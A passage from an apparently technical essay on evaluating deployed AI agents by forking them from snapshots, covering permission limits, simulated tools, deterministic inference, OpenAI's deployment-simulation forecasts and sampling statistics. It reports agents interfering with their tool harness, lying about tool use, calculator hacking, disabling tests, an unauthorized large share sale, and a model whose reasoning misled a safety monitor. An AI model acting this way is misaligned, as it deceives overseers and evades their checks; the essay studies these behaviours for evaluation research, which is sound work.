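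The guarantee also depends on three strong assumptions: trusted software sees every tool call, the possible calls form a finite set that the software has registered in advance, and each update to its records happens completely or not at all. A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection can write commands that nobody registered. The OpenAI agents that interfered with the system running their tool calls would have violated the first assumption. "Safe" here means only that the agent obeys the policy and can still finish its task, so a harmful action that the policy allows would still count as safe.

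### Giving the fork fewer permissions

Zhang's Agent libOS limits what a fork can do from the start. It gives the fork only the permissions that were in the snapshot, that the original agent still holds, and that the task's limits allow. This excludes permissions that have expired or been revoked since the snapshot. It also drops permissions with a limited number of uses, so that twenty forks can't each use the same one-time approval.

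Zhang tested this by turning off the step that reduces permissions and running 33 scripted tasks. Without that step, one of 120 actions was unauthorized, compared with none of 119 in the full system. No model chose the actions, so the test shows that the safeguard can prevent a violation but doesn't measure how often a real agent would commit one. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action went through, Agent libOS records the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the action.

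Removing a fork's permissions can make an evaluation less informative. For example, the original might be able to pay immediately, while the fork has to ask for approval again. If the fork asks and waits, the evaluator learns little about what the original would do. It is better to let the fork keep its apparent permissions and intercept its calls before they reach the real service.

Transaction systems for agents already do something similar. *Cordon* (2026) holds back outside actions until the whole task passes a set of checks, because it can't treat them as recoverable once they have gone out. *Atomix* (2026) was built partly for agents that explore several plans at once, since the plans they abandon can leave effects behind. In a test of irreversible messages, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. An evaluator could hold back everything a fork tries to send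 and never release it, which is enough as long as the fork doesn't need a reply.

### Four substitutes for live access

Evaluators can supply replies in four main ways, which differ most when the fork makes a call that the original never made.

| Substitute | A call the original also made | A call the original never made |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | Returns the original result | Has no matching result, so the run stops or the fork gets a wrong answer |
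| Read-only access | Returns the service's current answer | Answers questions but blocks changes |
| Copied environment | Runs the call on the copy | Runs the call on the copy, within the limits of its data and rules |
| Tool simulator | Can repeat the original result if it has the record | Generates a plausible result |

Recorded responses are the most faithful while the fork follows the original's path. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that lets developers run chosen calls live and take the rest from a record. When an agent calls a tool for the third time, Chronicle returns the third recorded result for that tool. If the number of calls differs from the record, Chronicle stops with an error, but it doesn't detect a changed order if the number of calls matches. Because it looks up results by tool name and position, a fork that asks about a different customer could receive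 the original customer's data.

Chawla and Koul designed Chronicle to test repairs to an agent's code. In one of their six recorded incidents, an agent sold about $190,000 of shares in response to a request for about $1,000. In all six, the faulty code failed the tests and the repaired code passed. But fixed stand-ins replaced the model, so the results don't show how long a live model's calls would keep matching the recording. They may stop matching soon. If each call has a 95% chance of matching, only 36% of forks will still match the recording after 20 calls.

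Read-only access gives a fork real answers to new questions, but those answers reflect the service's current state, not its state at the step where the fork starts. A fork from step 160 might find the payment the original made at step 161 and conclude there is nothing left to do. If the harness returns a fake confirmation for the fork's own payment, the firm's list of payments won't show it, and the fork may try again. Reading can also do harm. A search query can send confidential data to another company, and opening a message can mark it as read before its intended recipient has seen it.

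Each fork can have its own copy of the environment that accepts and stores changes, but it is difficult to make the copy behave like the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes software replicas of tools for personal applications, built from observations of how the real tools behave. To test 14 tools from Lark, a workplace messaging service, the researchers took 50 real interactions, worked out the starting state of each, and loaded it into the replica. On two measures of text similarity, the replica's replies were about three times as close to the real ones as those of a version based only on documentation, which tended to return generic errors. Such a replica can handle a new call if it contains the state the call depends on, but an evaluator usually can't obtain another company's private records to load into it.

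A tool simulator can respond to almost anything, so the main concern is whether its responses are right. In a *SynthTools* (2025) test, a simulator matched the correct result in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a login was checked before or after the other inputs. At this accuracy, if errors were independent, only about 28% of 20-call runs would be error-free. *Gecko* (2026) measured how simulated tools affected a language model that judged whether agents had completed their tasks. The model recognized 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, while its accuracy on failures stayed at 87.5%.

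Actions that change something are much harder to simulate. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, a service's complete state and the tool's code, and asked them to predict both the tool's reply and the new state. All seven predicted the state almost perfectly when a call changed nothing, but did far worse when a call changed it. When a call changed three to six values, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the reply correctly in 76.5% of cases but the new state in only 8.5%. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and the scoring required an exact match, so some of the errors may be trivial. Still, a simulator could convincingly confirm the $500 payment and then, ten steps later, report a balance that doesn't include it.

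### OpenAI's simulated coding agents

Williams and colleagues combined these methods. They took about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own employees, using only traffic for which the full state of the code was available. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. The model under test, the newer GPT-5.5, continued them from a real prefix, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The copied state therefore consisted of the conversation and the code.

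The simulator had four aids:

- **The original run.** It could return the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. This also let it reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
- **The code as it was at the time.** For commands that needed no network or other external state, the simulator could run the command in a container and return the real output.
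- **A database of past tool calls.** Calls and responses from other conversations showed it what a given tool's results usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** It could look up what a request would probably have returned.

For a call the original never made, the simulator could often run the command or look up the answer instead of inventing it. The original run becomes less useful as the new model's actions differ more from the old model's.

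To measure realism, the researchers gave another copy of GPT-5.4, the discriminator, a shared prefix and two versions of the final turn in random order, and asked it to pick the real version over the simulated one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated version half the time. The aids raised the share of simulated runs that it judged real from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid they tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

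The researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own earlier runs, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. For an evaluation, this is more direct evidence than the discriminator's verdicts because it concerns what the agent does with the simulated results. It covers only the final turn and the kinds of misbehavior the researchers tracked.

### What parity leaves untested

The simulator and the discriminator were both built on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. If GPT-5.4 has learned the wrong error code for a payment service, the simulator may output that code and the discriminator may accept it. The researchers alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's over eight rounds. This made the test harder for the simulator, but it can't supply information that the model lacks. A discriminator based on another company's model would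 be more independent. Evaluators could also plant known errors in real tool results and count how many the discriminator catches. If it misses most of them, parity is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

An average of 49.5% could also hide a serious problem in rare cases. If the discriminator guessed at random on 99% of pairs and always spotted the simulation in the other 1%, the result would be exactly 49.5%. That 1% might include the payments, deletions and messages to outsiders that matter most to a safety test. The evaluator should report results separately for read-only calls and calls that change something.

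Testing only the final turn misses errors that build up over time. Each result might look realistic by itself while the results gradually stop agreeing with one another. For example, if a simulated payment is confirmed but never reaches the balance, a discriminator that sees only the confirmation can't detect the error. Over hours of work, a fork could spend much of its time investigating contradictions that the simulator created.

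How realistic the simulated services need to be depends on the misbehavior being tested. To learn whether the billing agent would pay the wrong account, the evaluator can stop the fork as soon as it writes the payment call, before the simulator has to answer. Testing whether the agent would hide a wrong payment afterwards requires convincing the fork that the money has gone, so every later balance, receipt and complaint from the reseller has to be consistent with that payment.

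## How closely a fork behaves like the original

A fork can be a perfect copy of an agent and still act differently from the original. Suppose a billing agent is forked at step 140, when it has a 60% chance of rerunning the tests and a 39% chance of editing a file. The fork might rerun the tests while the original edits a file, even though both started from the same state.

A fork can match its original by repeating the steps the original took, or by being as likely as the original to take each possible step. An investigator studying why an agent deleted a table may need exact repetition, for example to examine the model's internal activity at that moment. An evaluator estimating *p*(*s*) needs distributional fidelity, meaning that the probabilities match. Twenty forks that repeated the original's steps would give this evaluator the same outcome twenty times.

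### One outcome per original

The original continues only once from any state, so a single snapshot provides very little evidence about whether forks take each action with the same probability as the original. If 15% of forks delete a test and the original doesn't, the original's probability of deleting it could have been 15%, but it could also have been 5% or 30%. Disagreement between one fork and its original is also weak evidence that the fork is unfaithful. If a perfect fork and its original each have a 15% chance of deleting a test, they will make the same choice in only about 75% of cases (0.15² + 0.85²).

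The evaluator has to compare forks with originals over many snapshots. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the original misbehaved within *k* steps of snapshot *i*, and 0 otherwise. Let *p̂*ᵢ be the share of forks from that snapshot that misbehaved. If the forks are faithful, the average of *y*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ should be close to zero, both overall and within groups of similar snapshots. The group averages can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average. For example, forks that misbehave 10% of the time in every state would match, on average, originals that misbehave 20% of the time in half the states and never in the others.

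Checking whether forks misbehave as often as the originals takes a lot of data. Suppose originals misbehave after 1% of snapshots and forks after 1.5%. With one fork per snapshot, an evaluator would need about 7,700 snapshots for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If originals misbehaved after 35 in 100,000 snapshots, detecting the same relative difference would take more than 200,000. Extra forks per snapshot help only up to a point, because each original still supplies one outcome. Common actions, such as rerunning a test, are much easier to compare, but forks that match the originals on those could still differ on rare ones.

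### Why runs from the same state diverge

Random sampling can make two runs diverge early, and later steps build on those early choices. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in business software, describes decision points where small sampling differences lead the same agent to take very different courses of action, such as which application to open first and whether to retry a failed operation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 runs on coding tasks, runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then used different strategies. A fork that works for an hour is therefore unlikely to repeat its original's steps.

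Runs differ even at a temperature of zero, which removes the random sampling. In the same 60,000 runs, benchmark scores at temperature zero had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the remaining variation to rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

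A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. Other customers' simultaneous requests can therefore change the last digits of the billing agent's calculation. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks. All later text then builds on that word. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier tests of hosted models in which repeated runs, with settings meant to make them identical, had gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores.

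Rounding seriously hinders exact repetition but probably matters little for estimating risk, because it changes the probabilities by tiny amounts and has no obvious tendency to make harmful actions more likely. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured misbehavior. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making models deterministic, on the view that variability is essential to how they work.

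### What deterministic inference fixes and costs

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference for a fixed model and deployment. Any two requests with the same prompt and starting random state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next word, at every position both requests reach. They therefore also produce the same words.

The model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer modes that aim for reproducible output by keeping the order of arithmetic the same for every batch. Zhao and colleagues found that such modes can reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. In one test with 32 requests, the time to generate the next word for each request rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

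CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps most of the fast arithmetic and controls the shape of the batches instead. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to the same size. This brought the time down to 32.6 milliseconds, and total output was 15% to 324% higher than with vLLM's deterministic mode. The researchers support its guarantee with a proof, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each, far less than an agent produces. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in hardware, software version or number format.

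While the original agent works, the server can keep its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. A fork restored three days later has to recompute them, and it processes all at once the text that the original generated one word at a time. Qin and colleagues tested whether these differences change the scores in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, using two configurations of each. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. In comparisons of text generated word by word with the same text processed at once, the best configuration gave identical scores in 192 of 384 cases, and the other three in five or fewer. Many of these mismatches may be too small to change a word, but an investigator couldn't count on the fork repeating the original exactly.

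Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a computer-checked proof. In a simulated agent workload, it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but it was slower than the ordinary modes and SGLang's deterministic modes. It runs on a single graphics processor and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only part of the network and are common among large models.

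An investigator can't add determinism after an incident. The original must already have been running in a deterministic mode, and someone must have saved its random state. A company would therefore have to do both all the time to be ready for a rare investigation, which might slow down other users' requests as well as the agent's. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that was handling 11 requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, which cut the server's throughput by 56%.

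LLM-42 avoids this by generating text quickly, checking it with a deterministic calculation, and regenerating any parts that differ. This works well when few requests need determinism. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on three models, it discarded 18% to 45% of the quickly generated tokens, which gives some idea of how easily rounding changes a text.

Exact repetition could also help an evaluator who is mainly interested in risk. If a fork has the original's random state and receives the recorded tool results, it should repeat the original word for word on a deterministic server. If it doesn't, the snapshot or the set-up has missed something. Once the fork passes this test, the evaluator can give each new fork different random numbers and start measuring *p*(*s*).

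### Differences that change the probabilities

Sampling adds random variation between runs but no bias, so its effect averages out over many forks. Other differences between a fork and its original can change how likely each outcome is, and running more forks won't remove that error.

A fork may behave differently from the original if it lacks the original's reasoning. Many models reason in text before they act, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside evaluators generally can't see this text. A customer's transcript of the billing agent might contain its commands but not its reasons for them. If the agent had concluded in its reasoning that a test was unreliable, the fork would have to work this out again and might reach a different conclusion. The missing reasoning makes no difference if the harness had already removed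 it from the original's context.

The system prompt can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models caused harm, such as making unauthorized payments, in deliberately difficult simulated office work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8% of cases, but in only 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval. For GPT-6 Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Forks that lacked the policy would therefore more than double Sol's apparent risk but barely change Astra's, so an evaluator couldn't correct the error by using the same multiplier for both models. Prompts can also raise the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's tendency to go beyond what users intended could be more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence.

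A fork may behave differently from the original if the provider has updated the model. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published earlier. The software around the model can differ too. When OpenAI resampled responses for the system card, it tested the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so it expected fewer prohibited responses in real use.

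Protecting users' privacy can alter a fork. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before it resamples them, and it suspects that this led its grader to wrongly flag some responses as fabricating facts. An evaluator who replaced the names in the billing agent's notes could cause a similar problem, because the notes might no longer match the database.

Simulated tools are another source of error, and a stronger model may be better at spotting them. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from each pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so nearly half the time in the earlier study.

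### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues measured the combined effect of such differences using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A newer model wrote the next response in sampled conversations, and GPT-5 Thinking graded it for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered prohibited content, such as harassment, and most of the others covered dishonesty or poor conduct, such as lying about tool use. After each release, the researchers graded the new model's real responses in the same way. They copied no state except the conversation text. Because that text came from real use, the models showed little more evaluation awareness than in production.

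The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test; the researchers made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were blind to the results but weren't made entirely before release.

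The simulation was good at predicting whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease. OpenAI's usual tests cover nine categories of prohibited content, using prompts that have caused trouble for earlier models. Across the three model changes, there were 13 cases where the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7.

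In five cases only one method was right, and each time it was the simulation. If the two methods had been equally likely to be the right one, this would happen by chance about once in 32 times, but that calculation assumes the cases are independent, and they aren't fully. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in any model and so couldn't show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

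Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change would also correlate strongly with the real rates.

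Williams and colleagues therefore also compared the simulation with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The table shows five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
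| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better than the simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence that it was more accurate (*p* = 0.66). The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed number of cases, so large errors in common categories count heavily. The simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools and its failure in forecasting fabricated facts nearly cancelled out.

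The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but a developer can't use this comparison to decide which method to trust before a release, because they don't yet know which categories will change.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast could go wrong because GPT-5.4's users had different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulation differed from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Let *R* be the real rate of some misbehavior, *r*₅.₂ the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*₅.₄ the rate when it continues its own. Then

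*R* / *r*₅.₂ = (*R* / *r*₅.₄) × (*r*₅.₄ / *r*₅.₂).

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the error from the environment, and the second is the error from the change in conversations. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel.

Resampling GPT-5.4 on its own conversations is the closest that this study comes to forking, because the model and history are the same and only the next response is new. With a perfect copy of the environment, *R* / *r*₅.₄ would equal 1, apart from random variation. But the environment caused the largest errors. Without the error it contributed, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

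The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate predicted from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. A simulated copy of GPT-5.4 continuing its own conversations would therefore have shown this behavior in at most about 4 of every 100,000 responses, missing nearly nine in ten cases.

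Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the production service, a mismatch they have since corrected. They don't say exactly how this suppressed calculator hacking. The behavior requires a browser tool, so a difference in how the simulation presented or ran that tool is a plausible cause. Most other categories had much smaller errors, so forks can be accurate on average and still fail to reproduce a particular behavior.

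### Later versions of the simulation

OpenAI used the method in its system cards while still improving it. In April 2026, it acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases", which it found by comparing GPT-5.4's real responses with ones resampled from the same model. By July, the match was better. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations, the median error for prohibited content was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behavior, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain.

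OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. After the earlier miss, this result would be more reassuring if OpenAI had shown that the new simulation could reproduce the behavior in a model known to have it. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real outcomes.

Comparing two models in the same simulated environment reduces the effect of the environment's flaws. If the simulation halves every rate, a model that misbehaves twice as often as another will still appear to do so. OpenAI now bases its predicted changes on such comparisons. In September, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. The method fails if the environment affects the two models differently, as the approval policy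 did for these two models in the tests of office work. It also can't give the actual rate for either model, which an estimate of *p*(*s*) requires.

### From one response to a long run

Williams and colleagues graded only the next response. In early experiments, simulating several turns of conversation didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. That may hold for chat, but an agent can take hundreds of steps, and small errors can add up. Suppose the fork and the original differ at every step by at most *ε* in the probability of any event, including any tool result. After *k* steps, their probabilities of misbehaving can differ by at most *kε*. If *ε* is half a percentage point, this limit is 10 points after 20 steps and 100 points after 200, at which point it no longer rules out any difference. The actual difference may be far smaller, but an evaluator can establish that only by comparing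 long forks with what the originals did over the same number of steps.

The chat study also left out many settings in which agents work. It excluded business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, coding agents, and customers who reach the models through their own software. It also excluded conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The simulation didn't fully reproduce the state of the tools. The separate study of OpenAI's coding agents addressed some of these gaps, but it too graded only the final turn.

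Even with this much data, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure misbehavior that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The timing of the sample also matters. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. If the same is true of agents, a company would have to recheck its forks every few months.

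### What outsiders can test

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

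In a companion study of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such predictions to tell common misbehavior from very rare misbehavior, but not to detect a 50% increase. WildChat's old public conversations were enough to bring out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. This fits the conclusion that the later miss came from the environment.

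Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their grading without it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader that can't see a model's doubts has trouble telling whether the model hid them. These tests hid the reasoning only from the grader, so they don't show what happens when a fork starts without the original's reasoning.

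WildChat is least useful for predicting the behavior that matters most in agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Such ratios can become extreme when a category has very few cases, but the predictions were also significantly worse in their statistical test. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the models continuing them had almost no accumulated state.

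## Estimating risk from repeated forks and finding the cause

Even if forks matched their originals perfectly, a company would still have to decide which moments to copy and how many forks to run from each. Most of an agent's risk may come from a few states. If the snapshots miss those states, the agent will look safer than it is, however many forks the company runs.

### From forks to a rate

Suppose the company wants to know how often its billing agents disable tests. It divides their work into blocks of 20 steps and saves a snapshot at the start of *n* blocks chosen at random. It has to choose the blocks in advance, or save snapshots on a schedule, because it can't snapshot an agent's state after the agent has moved past it. It then starts *m* forks from each snapshot and lets each run for 20 steps.

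The share of forks from snapshot *i* that disable a test, *p̂*ᵢ, is an estimate of *p*(*s*ᵢ), the probability of misbehavior from that state. The average over all the snapshots,

*μ̂* = (*p̂*₁ + *p̂*₂ + … + *p̂*ₙ) / *n*,

is an estimate of the overall rate per block. If the rate is 0.9% and the agents work through 1,000 blocks a day, the company should expect about nine blocks a day with a disabled test. Long jobs contain more blocks, so they count for more in this average. That is right for a rate per hour of work but not for a rate per job.

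The estimate can be wrong because the snapshots happen to include too many or too few dangerous states, or because the forks from a given state happen to behave unusually well or badly. Its variance has one term for each:

Var(*μ̂*) = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* · *m*).

*B* is the variance of *p*(*s*) across states. *W* is the variance from chance within a state, averaged over states, or the average of *p*(*s*) · (1 − *p*(*s*)). Running more forks from each snapshot reduces only the second term. A million forks from each of ten snapshots would still leave an error of *B* / 10.

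The ratio *c* = *B* / (*B* + *W*) is the correlation between the outcomes of two forks from the same snapshot. If *c* is zero, a second fork from the same snapshot is as informative as one from a new snapshot. Extra forks add nothing when *c* is one, because all forks from a snapshot then have the same outcome. *N* forks, with *m* from each snapshot, give as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *c*) independent runs.

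### Two hundred snapshots or fifty

Suppose a hypothetical agent misbehaves with probability 0.001 in 98% of states and 0.4 in the other 2%. Its overall rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.9%, and 89% of its failures come from that 2% of states. The between-state variance *B* is about 0.0031 and the within-state variance *W* is about 0.0058, so *c*, the between-state share of the total variance, is about 0.35.

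The company can afford 4,000 runs. It should expect about 36 failures however it divides them, but the designs differ greatly in reliability.

| Design | Chance of missing every dangerous state | Standard error of the estimated rate | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 snapshots, 1 fork each | Practically zero | 0.15 points | 4,000 |
| 200 snapshots, 20 forks each | 1.8% | 0.41 points | About 520 |
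| 50 snapshots, 80 forks each | 36% | 0.80 points | About 140 |

If the 50 snapshots include no dangerous state, the company will see about four failures and estimate a rate of 0.1%, a ninth of the true one. If it also treats the 4,000 runs as independent, its 95% confidence interval will be roughly 0.03% to 0.26%, which excludes the true rate. Calculating the interval from the spread between snapshots is generally the right method, but it doesn't help here because 50 ordinary snapshots all look alike. The company can still say that dangerous states probably make up less than about 6% of the total (3/50). If agents misbehave 40% of the time in such states, the overall rate could be as high as 2.5%.

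A similar correlation limited an experiment in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of security incidents. Anthropic paused the record of one run at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time just after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions. Anthropic noted that collecting more answers at the same points would barely improve the precision, because answers from each point are highly correlated.

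Snapshots can be correlated too. The billing agent's states at steps 100 and 140 share most of their history, so 50 snapshots from one job may give little more information than one. The company should take snapshots from many jobs and calculate its uncertainty from how much the results vary between jobs.

One fork per snapshot gives the most precise rate for a given number of runs, but snapshots also cost money. The company has to store each one and may have to build substitutes for the outside services that its forks will use. If a snapshot costs *C* times as much as a fork, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from about

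*m* = √(*C* · (1 − *c*) / *c*)

forks per snapshot. In the example, that is one or two if snapshots and forks cost the same, and about four if a snapshot costs ten times as much. Twenty would be the best choice only if a snapshot cost over 200 times as much as a fork.

The other reason to run several forks is to find out which states are dangerous. Williams and colleagues generated one new response for each sampled point in a conversation, which suits their aim of forecasting overall rates. But a single response per point can't distinguish a small risk in every conversation from a large risk in a few. A company might deal with a few dangerous states by detecting them and pausing the agent, but a small risk everywhere would probably require changing the model.

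The company could do both in two stages. Single forks from 4,000 snapshots of the invented agent would produce about 32 failures from dangerous states and four from ordinary ones. Running twenty more forks from each of those 36 snapshots would take only 720 extra runs and separate the two groups almost perfectly, since a dangerous state would produce about eight further failures and an ordinary one almost always none. The company should leave the first fork out of its estimate of *p*(*s*) for these states, since it selected them because that fork failed. It would also miss the roughly 48 dangerous snapshots whose single fork behaved well.

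### Oversampling suspicious snapshots

Random sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations where misbehavior is likely, then correct for the resulting bias.

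Suppose an automatic check that takes little compute flags 5% of the invented agent's snapshots, perhaps because the agent holds a password and its last three commands have failed. The flagged snapshots include 90% of the dangerous states. The company samples 100 flagged and 100 unflagged snapshots and runs 20 forks from each.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all snapshots | 5% | 95% |
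| Snapshots sampled | 100 | 100 |
| True rate of misbehavior | 14.5% | 0.18% |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 0.72 points | 0.17 points |

The plain average over the sampled snapshots would be about 7.3%, eight times too high. The company corrects this by weighting each group by its share of all snapshots, which gives 0.05 × 14.5% + 0.95 × 0.18%, or about 0.9%. The standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.22 percentage points, so the same 4,000 runs are as precise as about 1,900 independent runs instead of 520.

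More generally, a snapshot *i* that had probability *π*ᵢ of entering the sample gets a weight proportional to 1/*π*ᵢ. This works only if the company knows these probabilities and none is zero. If it tests only flagged snapshots, the unflagged ones have zero probability of being sampled, and no weighting can recover their share of the risk.

The estimate is most fragile where the check misses dangerous snapshots. In the example, about one unflagged snapshot in 500 is dangerous, so a sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including one. If it includes none, the estimated rate will be about 0.08 points too low on average. If it includes one, that snapshot will add about 0.38 points, and dismissing it as an outlier would bias the estimate downward.

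A check that reads the agent's reasoning may be unreliable in the cases that matter. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A company could run such a check both with and without the reasoning and oversample the snapshots where the results differ.

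### An earlier use of frozen decision points

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents from saved moments in *MIRAGE-Bench* to study hallucinated actions, such as clicking a button that isn't there or assuming that a failed step worked. They ran agents on tasks from six existing benchmarks and picked by hand the steps where such an action was likely. For each step, they saved the model's full input (instructions, history and latest observation). To get more cases, they had o4-mini rewrite part of the observation. They then gave the saved inputs to 13 models and judged each model's next action.

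Among the 11 models with complete results, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. The rate varied more by situation than by model. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of cases where the user's goal was impossible, 35% where the history contained repeated actions, and none where a pop-up appeared. The method is now more useful than the figures, because the models are old and the automatic judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time.

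The overall rates depend on the mix of situations the researchers chose. If 1% of an agent's decisions involved an impossible goal and the rest involved only pop-ups, GPT-4o's rates would imply hallucinations in about 0.6% of decisions, far below its benchmark average of 34%. To estimate the rate in deployment, an evaluator needs to know how often each kind of situation arises there.

Zhang and colleagues also took only one action per snapshot, at a temperature of zero, so that others could reproduce their results. But at that setting, a model that would normally have a 40% chance of a harmful action and a 60% chance of one particular safe action may choose the safe one every time. This method could therefore make all the invented agent's dangerous states look safe.

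The researchers recommended that later work let agents continue from such points instead of judging a single action. Several later studies have gone further. Shen and colleagues ran eight full continuations from each restart point, and Williams and colleagues sampled their starting points at random from real use. None of them combined random snapshots of deployed agents with repeated long forks from each snapshot, which estimating *μ* requires.

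### Changing one part of the state

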